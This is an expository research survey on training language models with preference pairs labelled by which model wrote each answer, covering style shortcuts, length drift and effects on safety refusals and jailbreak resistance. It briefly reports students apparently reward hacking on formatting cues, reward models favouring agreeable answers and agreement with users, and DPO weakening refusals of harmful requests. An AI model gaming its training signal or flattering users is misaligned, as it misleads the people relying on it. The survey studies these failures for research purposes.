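The gap in quality between two models is an average, and the gap between two individual answers can be much larger or smaller. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the generator-level gap, the difference in ability between the two models, from the sample-level gap, the difference in quality between two particular answers. The paper studies both gaps in reasoning models, with Nemotron-8B as the student and mathematics problems as prompts.

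Preference pairs that favoured s1-7B's answers over s1-3B's, both small reasoning models, also improved the student. The gain was about as large as with pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, even though a checker had confirmed which of the DeepSeek answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made the student worse.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B for the rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores on mathematics barely changed, possibly because the student was already good at it. Scores on science and code, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. The gaps within pairs also widened. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence, which is how well each step follows from the one before. The average gap in step coherence was 0.96 with s1-7B and 2.08 with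 Nemotron-49B. This experiment cannot settle the argument over chosen quality, because using a stronger model for the chosen answers both improved them and widened the gap.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the student learns from correct answers being preferred to incorrect ones. They took all the answers from one model, Nemotron-4B, and paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect. The student scored 71.1 on mathematics before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, but even the reverse produced a gain.

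Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That is plausible for pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, but less so for the reversed pairs, since wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with quality, and a total spread of 1.1 points makes the explanations hard to tell apart.

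Researchers can also use the gap within a pair to choose training data. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs that favoured s1-32B's answers over s1-3B's. For each rated quality, they selected the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps. On hard mathematics problems, students trained on these subsets scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select on.

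Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, apply the same idea before judging. They collect answers from 30 models, predict the quality of each with a reward model, and send a judge only the pair predicted to have a wide gap. Their data matched or beat data from older methods with as little as a sixth of the annotations. They also report that the model-size recipe performs well only with DPO. Geng and colleagues, however, had some success with SimPO, a close relative of DPO that needs no reference model; the Tülu student trained with it scored 62.4.

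## Learning who wrote the answer: style shortcuts and style drift

In a single-pair dataset, a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model writes every rejected one. Both the better quality of the larger model's answers and its habits, such as frequent lists or a fixed way of presenting a final result, then predict the label, and the student can learn either. Curci and colleagues attribute their students' small gains to such habits, but Geng and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues got good results from the same kind of data.

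### How well a habit predicts the label

Take a spurious feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that contain a list, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Suppose someone has to guess which answer in a pair is the chosen one and can see only whether each has a list. If only one does, they pick that one, and otherwise they toss a coin. Their accuracy is

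$$\text{Acc}=P(\text{only chosen has it})+\tfrac12P(\text{both or neither})$$

The probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1, so the same accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between $P(\text{only chosen has it})$ and $P(\text{only rejected has it})$. Pairs in which both answers have a list add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so that difference is simply $p_c-p_r$:

$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

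The absolute value covers habits that are more common in the smaller model, where the best guess is the answer without the feature.

Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. If the models write independently, only the chosen answer has a list in 56% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 6%. The guess is right in the 56% and in half of the remaining 38%, which makes 75%, as the formula predicts. (Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the result holds without it.)

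A student can use many habits at once. If five independent clues are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the larger model will still use lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Occasional labelling mistakes go in different directions and partly cancel out over a large dataset, but this difference consistently favours lists.

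An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. In a dataset that is half mathematics and half coding, the larger model might use headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. Both models use headings half the time overall, so headings seem not to predict the label. But within each subject they predict it with 90% accuracy, and the student can infer the subject from the prompt.

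### What DPO does with the habit

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a simple model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. For this model, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training every pair counts equally, so the first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average difference. A habit with a large average difference therefore gets a large weight from the first step, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Moya and colleagues also find that a feature with no average difference can gain weight indirectly, because it correlates with something that does matter.

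In the list example, only one answer has a list in 62 of the pairs, and it is the chosen answer in 56 of them. If lists were the only thing the student could learn, the loss would be lowest when its margin in favour of a list was log(56/6), or about 2.2. This margin depends on the proportions, not on the number of pairs.

At a margin of 2.2, a pair in which only the chosen answer has a list has a weight of about 0.10 in the DPO update, down from 0.5 at the start. The pair then contributes little to training, even if its chosen answer also contains better reasoning that the student has yet to learn. A style shortcut can therefore hinder learning even when the habit itself is harmless.

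Moya and colleagues prove, for their simple model, that even unlimited data from the same source does not remove the error that appears once the habit stops predicting quality. They tested this on a language model with invented comparisons between hotels, in which price, distance and rating decided which hotel was better. Other details, such as lobby size and year of renovation, correlated with the right choice in the training data. After DPO, the model ranked 92% of new pairs correctly when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers suppressed it and 64% when they reversed it.

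### Single pairs against judged data

Curci and colleagues started from the judge-ranked dataset that the Allen Institute made for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. For each single-pair version, they kept the prompts and took new answers from two models of the same family. Each run used length-normalised DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs.

The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points. The OLMo2 1B column covers four benchmarks. The last column averages over four other students (Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B) on seven benchmarks.

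| Training data | Chosen answer is longer | OLMo2 1B after SFT | Four other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judged | 55% of pairs | +4.80 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 | 0.0 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 | +0.5 |

OLMo2 1B averaged a change of −0.14 across the five single pairs. The other four students gained from single pairs in 17 of 20 combinations, but in 18 of the 20 they gained less than from the judged data. So single-pair training usually did no harm, and the main finding is that it helped little.

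Differences in answer length don't explain these results. Qwen3 4B's answer is longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters, while the lengths hardly differ in the OLMo2 pairs. Yet OLMo2 1B did better on the Qwen3 pairs, and the four other students did better on the OLMo2 pairs. Which pairs work better depends on the student, which suggests that no single property of the data decides the outcome.

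Curci and colleagues therefore looked for subtler differences in style. They had two pairs of models answer the GSM8K mathematics problems and reduced each answer to 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final result, but not length. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the larger model's answers from the smaller one's. They report its performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random answer from the larger model above a random answer from the smaller one, so guessing would give 50%. It reached 83% on one of the OLMo2 pairs with almost no length difference, and 100% on another pair, which they included as an extreme case.

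They also tracked how many training pairs the student ranked correctly as it learned. This figure was about 27% higher for single pairs than for judged data, although the benchmark scores were lower. They interpret this as reward hacking because they say both datasets have the same underlying difference in quality. But replacing every answer changes that difference too. A 32-billion-parameter model beats one with 0.6 billion fairly reliably, while a judge choosing between several good answers has to compare answers closer in quality and makes more mistakes. Pairs with a clear winner would be easier to rank even if style played no part.

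The study shows that the answers are easy to tell apart by formatting, at least in school mathematics, and that the students improved less. But it does not test the effect of the habits themselves by training the same student on the same pairs with uniform formatting. Curci and colleagues consider this impractical on such a varied dataset because nobody can list all the habits in advance.

### Drawing from more generators

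They tested this indirectly by using more generators. If the stronger model uses more lists in one pair of models and fewer in another, lists predict the label less well across the two pairs. For a pool of pairs, the accuracy formula uses the average of the signed differences. Three pairs with differences of +50, −30 and +10 points would allow 75%, 65% and 55% accuracy separately, but only 55% when mixed in equal parts. The pairs have to be mixed within each subject, or the student can again use a different rule for each subject.

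Pooling answers from several stronger models can't remove a trait that stronger models generally share. If they tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label no matter how many of them contribute.

Curci and colleagues built two pooled datasets without a judge. The first combined answers from seven of the eight models in their earlier pairs. For the second, they sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and coding, and always marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen.

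| Student | Judged | Average single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Drawing from nine generators helped three of the four students. Nearly all of the gain came from IFEval, the instruction-following test, where Qwen1.5 4B's score changed by −0.05 with single pairs and +9.11 with nine generators. On the other six benchmarks taken together, two students did about 0.4 points better with nine generators than with single pairs, and the other two did 1.1 and 0.3 points worse.

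The nine-generator dataset also differed in ways other than the number of models. IFEval was one of the tests used to rank the models, and the bottom tier included some very weak ones, so the pairs probably differed more clearly in instruction-following. The seven-generator dataset is the cleaner test because it reuses the earlier models. It improved on the average single pair by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three students and made almost no difference for Qwen1.5 4B.

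A larger pool of models makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't remove it. With either pool, a student that could recognise every model could still predict every label, because the label depends only on which models wrote the answers. If a judge chose the labels, recognising the models would no longer be enough, because the judge would sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer.

### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

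The successful studies compared single pairs with judged data too, and found them about equal.

| Student | Single pair | Change with single pair | Change with judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| OLMo2 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +6.2 | +5.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B (development version) | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +5.7 | +5.5 |

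All four students had been through SFT but not preference training. The averages cover different benchmarks, but this doesn't explain the conflict. On the benchmarks used for the OLMo2 1B figures (instruction-following, truthfulness and two mathematics tests), Geng and colleagues' OLMo2 7B student gained 6.1 points from its single pair and 7.0 from judged data.

The prompts are an unlikely cause, since both OLMo2 students trained on prompts from OLMo2's own preference data. The choice of pair cannot be the whole explanation either, because Ettinger and colleagues got a large gain with the same pair that Curci and colleagues used, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B with reasoning mode off.

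Mixing in judged data isn't necessary for success either, because the Olmo 3 student in the table was trained on single-pair data alone. Mixing did help with instruction-following, however. Single-pair data alone lowered that student's IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, and the mixture brought it back to 83.0. Instruction-following was also where the students of Curci and colleagues showed the largest gap between judged data and single pairs. Judged data raised OLMo2 1B's IFEval score by 7.8 points, while single pairs lowered it by 0.3 on average. But the students of Geng and colleagues gained 7.3 and 5.0 points on the same test from single pairs, close to their gains from judged data.

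The remaining possible explanations are the student and the tuning. OLMo2 1B is much smaller than the students that did well, and a small model may pick up formatting more easily than better reasoning. Curci and colleagues also trained three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but these were finished chat models that gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points even from judged data, so they had a smaller gain to lose.

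Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data needed a lower learning rate. A rate of $10^{-6}$, which they had also tried on the judged data, often caused a large drop in performance, and $10^{-7}$ frequently gave the best results. They extended their search to lower rates to keep the comparison fair, and they take the sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. But they fixed the number of steps, while Ettinger and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that too much of it lowered some scores. Some of Curci and colleagues' runs may simply have been too long.

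The relabelling experiment of Geng and colleagues comes closer to an intervention than the pooling tests do, because GPT-4o reversed about one label in five while the answers stayed the same. If the reversals were unrelated to style, the accuracy of a stylistic habit that had predicted the label 75% of the time would fall to 65%. If such habits had been holding the student back, it should have improved with the new labels, but it did slightly worse. The shortcut apparently did little harm for that student and that pair of models.

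Training OLMo2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for the larger students, with the same search over learning rates and dataset sizes, could help narrow this down, but neither study includes that run. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that single pairs can match judged data for some 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, and that a developer with a smaller student should test them before relying on them.

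### Cancelling the style signal

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, made the kind of intervention that the single-pair studies lack, though in a different setting. They trained a model on documents containing new facts, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them. The chosen answers were reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own, so the difference in style was much the same in every pair. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, and ordinary DPO therefore pushed the model away from correct answers because of how it had worded them.

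Their method uses a judge to find these pairs and swaps their labels. It also weights the swapped pairs so that the push towards the reference style cancels the push away from it. Suppose that, of five rejected answers, two are wrong and three are right. The two normal pairs have weight 1 and the three swapped pairs have weight 2/3, so the style terms are 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This leaves the difference between right and wrong answers.

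The new method improved accuracy, but ordinary DPO on the same questions and reference answers did not. This is good evidence that a style difference shared by all pairs can spoil preference training. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because swapping the labels also stops the student from unlearning correct answers. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the style difference is the same throughout. The method also needs a judge to compare the answers, a step that labelling single-pair data by authorship was meant to avoid.

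Another remedy keeps the original pairs and adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious features. Moya and colleagues label the ties at random. In the earlier example, 100 pairs included 56 in which only the chosen answer had a list and 6 in which only the rejected answer did. Suppose we add 62 ties in which one answer has a list, and label that answer as chosen in half of them. The counts become 87 and 37, and the best margin for a student that can use only the presence of a list falls from 2.2 to about 0.9.

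In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the correlation was suppressed and from 64% to 87% when it was reversed. Accuracy stayed at 92% on pairs like the training data. The hotels were easy to construct because the experimenters had decided which details mattered, but with real answers, somebody has to find or write pairs of equal quality.

A tie has no effect if the student already treats both answers alike. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose which ties to add. They change the spurious features of a chosen answer while keeping its content, measure how differently a DPO-trained model scores the two versions, and keep the ties with the largest differences. These ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random selection did. The method requires knowing which features to change, so it works better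 for length or bullet points than for habits nobody has noticed.

### Longer answers and heavier formatting

A student that learns habits from its training pairs will also show them in its own answers, and the easiest change to measure is length. Ettinger and colleagues found that models wrote considerably longer answers after training on unfiltered preference data. In a fifth of their single-pair data, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The figure for their judged data was 538, so using a judge had not solved the problem. Judges tend to favour longer answers themselves.

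Longer answers can be useful for mathematics, where the extra text may contain working, but they are tiresome in conversation. Ettinger and colleagues therefore filtered only the chat and multi-turn data by length, allowing the two answers in a pair to differ by at most 100 tokens. They tried several limits and compared the resulting models on performance and answer length.

The filter made the model's answers much shorter. It also lowered scores on some benchmarks, particularly mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH, but in informal tests the developers almost always preferred the filtered model. The filtered model also performed better after reinforcement learning. The developers suggest this is because the reinforcement learning stage of the 7-billion-parameter model limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model could do more within that limit. Training was also steadier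 when it started from the filtered model, while runs that started from a higher-scoring unfiltered model tended to become unstable or lose performance earlier.

The length-normalised loss also addresses this problem, by dividing each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can change the loss more than a short one. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a chosen answer of 500 tokens gains 5 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 1. With $\beta=0.1$, that adds 0.4 to the margin, although the student has learned nothing about which answer is better. With length normalisation, both answers gain 0.01 and the margin does not change.

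Yamamoto and Kawahara describe two alternatives. One explicitly corrects for the difference in length, and the other, SamPO, calculates the reward from an equal number of tokens in each answer.

None of these corrections changes which answers are in the data. If the chosen answers have more sections and examples, the student can still learn to add them, which will make its answers longer. Dividing by length also doesn't affect bold text or lists. Every run by Curci and colleagues used the normalised loss, and the single pairs still gave poor results.

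The heading experiment of Geng and colleagues is still the clearest measurement of formatting drift in a trained model. Training on a preference for three bold headings over two led to 81 headings. The researchers designed that dataset to isolate a single habit, so ordinary data should produce milder drift. Curci and colleagues measured formatting in the generators' answers, but not in the answers of the students they trained.

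Stock phrases are harder to track because the 11 features in that study cover only formatting, but the same arithmetic applies to them. An opening phrase that the larger model uses in 40% of its answers and the smaller one in 5% would predict the label with 67.5% accuracy, about as well as many formatting habits. A developer can count such phrases in both sets of answers before training and remove the worst ones, but has to notice them first.

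Switching from DPO to a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that give high scores for long answers, an agreeable tone or agreement with the user because these features correlated with people's preferences in the training data. A language model trained against such a reward model is then rewarded for producing more of these features.

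## Safety training on a stronger model's answers

Safety training teaches a student to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The chosen answer in a safety pair should be the safer one, but when the label is based only on which model wrote each answer, nobody has checked that it is safer. Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building safety pairs. Students trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own gave fully harmful answers nearly four times as often as students trained only on their own answers, which a reward model had ranked.

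### Seven datasets from the same prompts

The six students came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each first went through SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared answers written by models derived from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and trained each student on each dataset with DPO, using $\beta=0.1$ and three passes over the data.

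In three of the datasets, the rejected answer comes from the student. The chosen answer comes from GPT-4o in one, a larger open model in another, and SafeRLHF in the third, where it is the answer people preferred. In three other datasets, a reward model picks the best and worst of several answers. These answers come from the student alone, all six students, or a pool of 11 models that adds GPT-4o and four larger open models. The last dataset keeps SafeRLHF's own pairs and human labels.

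The safety test used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of direct requests for harmful help. Each student answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means fully harmful. The table shows the percentage of answers graded 5.

| Chosen over rejected | What sets the label | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of six students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer over the student's | Origin | 64 | 68 | 57 |
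| Larger open model's over the student's | Authorship | 50 | 68 | 55 |
| GPT-4o's over the student's | Authorship | 56 | 66 | 54 |
| Best over worst from six students | Reward model | 26 | 40 | 28 |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs | People | 27 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | Reward model | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Best over worst of the student's own | Reward model | 16 | 29 | 14 |

Each of the six students had its lowest figure when trained on its own ranked answers. This method was also the safest when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. With only 100 requests, a 10-point difference between two versions of a student could be chance, but a 40-point difference is too large to be.

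The narrow lead over the 11-model pool also depends on the measure. A second, cruder measure counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. On that measure, the pool was best or tied for best for all six students. Its average failure rate was 36%, compared with 54% for the student's own answers and 77% for the pairs with GPT-4o. Some of those failures are surely harmless, since a student can decline without using a standard phrase.

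Wang and colleagues give no score for the students before DPO, so training on the pairs with GPT-4o may have made the students less safe or may only have failed to make them safer. They also did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a student that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero.

General ability hardly depended on how the pairs were built. The researchers trained the students separately on UltraFeedback prompts and averaged their scores on five multiple-choice tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 56% and 58% with every dataset, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 63% with all of them. They conclude that the problem is specific to safety, but these tests don't measure how a student writes, and a steady average can hide changes that cancel out. For example, after learning to prefer GPT-4o's answers, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 50% on TruthfulQA,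 compared with 47% and 39% after training on the original dataset.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues blame superficial differences between GPT-4o's answers and the student's. The DPO loss on these pairs dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps and stayed there, while the loss on the student's own ranked answers fell slowly. Once a pair's loss falls to 0.01, the pair has about a fiftieth of its starting weight in the update, so the student learned very little from most of the three passes over the data.

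They also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The scores of the chosen and rejected answers overlapped a good deal when the student wrote both, but hardly at all when GPT-4o wrote one set and the student wrote the other.

Across all students and datasets, safety was best when the classifier did moderately well. Very easy pairs presumably let a student succeed by learning style. Very hard pairs may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

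However, answers can be easy to separate for a good reason. If GPT-4o refused every harmful request and the student complied with every one, a classifier could separate their answers perfectly by looking for refusals, and refusing is what the student should learn. The students' later behaviour suggests that they learned something else, but the classifier doesn't identify what. The datasets also differ in several ways, so the pattern does not prove that separability causes the harm.

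Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial difference by removing three candidate differences, one at a time, from the pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's answer to the student's. Training on the original pairs had produced fully harmful answers 51% of the time.

- Length: the student's answers were much longer than SafeRLHF's, so they matched the average lengths of the two sides. The figure became 49%.
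- Format: the student's answers contained stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols. After they removed these, the figure was 60%.
- Relevance: GPT-4 rated how closely each answer addressed the prompt, and they kept only pairs with equal ratings. The figure was 53%.

None of the three changes is clearly larger than chance on 100 requests, so none of these features explains the failure on its own. But a student can use several features together, and removing one leaves the others in place. Wang and colleagues suggest that subtler factors are involved. In all three controls, the student's answer was still always the rejected one, which may be the real problem.

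### Refusals marked as rejected

The students had already been through SFT on safety data, so they presumably refused some of the harmful requests in the training set. Labelling answers by which model wrote them marks those refusals as rejected.

Suppose that GPT-4o refuses 95% of the harmful prompts, the student refuses 60%, and their refusals are independent. In 38% of pairs only GPT-4o refuses, and training teaches the student to refuse, as intended. In 57% both refuse, and training makes the student's own refusal less likely in favour of GPT-4o's wording. In 3% only the student refuses, so the label is wrong. By the formula for style shortcuts, a preference for refusals would predict 67.5% of the labels, while a recognisable writing style could predict nearly all of them.

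When the training pairs favoured SafeRLHF's answer over the student's, 57% of the trained model's answers were fully harmful on average, slightly more than when the pairs favoured GPT-4o's. People had chosen the SafeRLHF answers, but Alpaca models had written them, so the experiment does not compare human writing with AI writing. It does show that the failure doesn't require a very strong teacher.

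SafeRLHF's original pairs contain the same preferred answers, but their rejected answers also come from SafeRLHF, and the average for those pairs is 26%. Replacing the rejected answers with the student's own therefore more than doubled the rate. With this change, the two answers in each pair have different authors, and the student's answer is rejected automatically, whatever it says, instead of by human comparison.

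The winning method also differs from the GPT-4o pairs in both respects, since it uses only the student's answers and has a reward model rank them. The 11-model pool is an intermediate case because its labels come from the same kind of ranking, but its answers come from many sources. The average falls from 54% with the GPT-4o pairs to 22% with the ranked pool and 14% with the student's own answers. About four fifths of the improvement on this path comes with the first step.

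That step changes more than the labels. In a pool, the same model's answers can be either preferred or rejected, so its style is a poorer guide to the label. Still, the pool included answers from GPT-4o and the four larger models, and students trained on it were far safer than those trained always to prefer a stronger model's answers. Adding those five models to the pool of six students even lowered the average from 28% to 22%. Stronger models' answers evidently do little harm in themselves, and the damage seems to come from always preferring them.

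A cleaner test would keep GPT-4o's answers and the student's but use a reward model to choose between them. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety scores omits it.

### When the student wrote neither answer

Pairs from two outside models avoid one of these faults, because the rejected answer is never one of the student's own refusals. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on the students they had trained this way. Three mainly test whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Higher scores in the table are better, and the last column shows how much better the larger generator did than the smaller one on the jailbreak tests.

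| Training of the Tülu 3 student | Refusal tests | Jailbreak tests | Average | Generators' gap on jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | n/a |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | +6.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | n/a |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 | −13.5 |

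Refusal of unsafe requests barely changed, a very different result from the one on AdvBench. So labelling answers by authorship does not always undo safety training, at least for a student model that starts with strong refusals. But resistance to jailbreaks fell in every case, and most for the pair that did best on general benchmarks.

Geng and colleagues suggest that this pair trained the student towards less safe behaviour, because Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. That fits the largest drop but not the others. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet the student trained on that pair still lost 8 points. The student trained on the judged data lost 11 points, so authorship labels can't be the only cause either. Geng and colleagues also suggest that the prompts, which all four datasets share, seldom produce answers that differ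 usefully in safety.

Olmo 3 provides a test at larger scale. About a tenth of the prompts in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct come from safety datasets. In the portion labelled by which model wrote each answer, Qwen3 32B's answer is chosen whether or not it refuses. Ettinger and colleagues report that preference training raised the average safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from 89.5 to 89.9 but lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 92.1 to 88.9.

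Results on one test, WildJailbreak, changed much more than these averages. The test mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. Before preference training, the 32-billion-parameter model refused 83.5% of the harmful requests and answered 86.9% of the harmless ones. Afterwards it refused only 51.5% of the harmful requests but answered 99.6% of the harmless ones. The smaller model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 80.9% to 72.5%, while its answer rate on harmless ones rose from 88.1% to 96.4%.

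Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, refuses 25.7% of the harmful requests in this test and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones. Both students moved towards that balance. On HarmBench, which is mostly undisguised harmful requests, both became safer and scored well above Qwen3 32B. The student may therefore learn useful refusals where the larger generator is clearly safer than the smaller one, and lose useful refusals where the larger generator usually complies. This explanation is tentative because the Instruct data also contains judged pairs.

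Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in an outside audit, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested the released 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of harmful prompts, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of unsafe final answers after each stage of training.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
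|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Think, AILuminate | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in all four rows. On AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, Instruct's unsafe answers rose from about 58 to 107. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a different model with a looser standard, also recorded more harmful compliance after DPO in both models.

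For Instruct, the audit disagrees with the developers' figures partly because the developers' average includes credit for answering harmless requests, while the audit used only harmful ones. That can't explain the results for Think, whose preference data depends entirely on authorship labels. In the developers' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Think model resisted harmful requests slightly better after DPO, and its average rose from 65.8 to 67.7. Latif and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and either difference could explain the conflict.

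Ettinger and colleagues trained one development model on several mixes of preference data but didn't report safety scores for those runs. The drop in safety might therefore come from DPO on any data aimed mainly at helpfulness. This is plausible because judged data also weakened resistance to jailbreaks in the Tülu 3 results.

### Safety data from the student itself

Later work has tested the other half of the argument, that a student learns safety best from its own answers. The most direct comparison uses imitation instead of preference pairs. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, then collected the models' reasoning and refusals. The models answered harmless prompts normally. The researchers filtered the answers with a separate safety model, then used SFT to train each student on its own remaining answers,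 without the instruction to refuse.

Their theoretical argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of its answers that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ its distribution over only those answers. For any source $r$ whose answers all pass the filter,

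$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the same for every source. If half of the student's answers pass, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The second term is zero only when the training answers follow the student's own filtered distribution, so training on any other source changes the student more than safety requires. The teacher's size does not appear in the formula, and a teacher no larger than the student can still write very differently from the student.

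The instruction to refuse also shifts the distribution. Lee, Park and colleagues prove only that this shift is smaller than the teacher's when a certain condition holds. A small divergence means the student changes little, which helps preserve its abilities but does not guarantee safety.

They compared their data with SafeChain, a dataset of a larger teacher model's answers to the same prompts. Their safety score averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so a lower score is better.

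| Student | Measure | Before | After SafeChain | After its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Safety (lower is better) | 48.2 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Reasoning (higher is better) | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Safety (lower is better) | 35.3 | 37.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Reasoning (higher is better) | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 |

The students' own answers did better on both measures at both sizes. But teacher data did not always fail. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 carefully selected answers from a larger teacher, lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's safety score to 25.6 without hurting its reasoning. The instruction to refuse also matters. When Lee, Park and colleagues left it out and only filtered ordinary answers, the students became less safe. So who wrote the answers can't explain all of the advantage over SafeChain.

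Other developers apply the same idea to preference pairs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers from a student before safety training and builds DPO pairs that balance helpfulness against safety. The paper argues that existing safety pairs often contain unnatural refusals that the student would almost never write, and that training on them encourages shortcuts. For similar reasons, the small Index model's safety pairs use refusals from its own SFT version as chosen answers.

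This approach needs a student that sometimes answers safely and sometimes doesn't. If a student gives unsafe answers 30% of the time, four independent samples will include at least one safe and one unsafe answer for about 75% of prompts. If it gives them 1% of the time, the share falls to about 4%, and most pairs will contain two safe answers.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this difficulty with a Mixtral model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning about safety rules. When the researchers sampled answers to 3,000 new prompts, the selected and rejected reasoning hardly differed, although the rejected reasoning should have contained faulty arguments. Such pairs have low separability, so the student can learn little from them.

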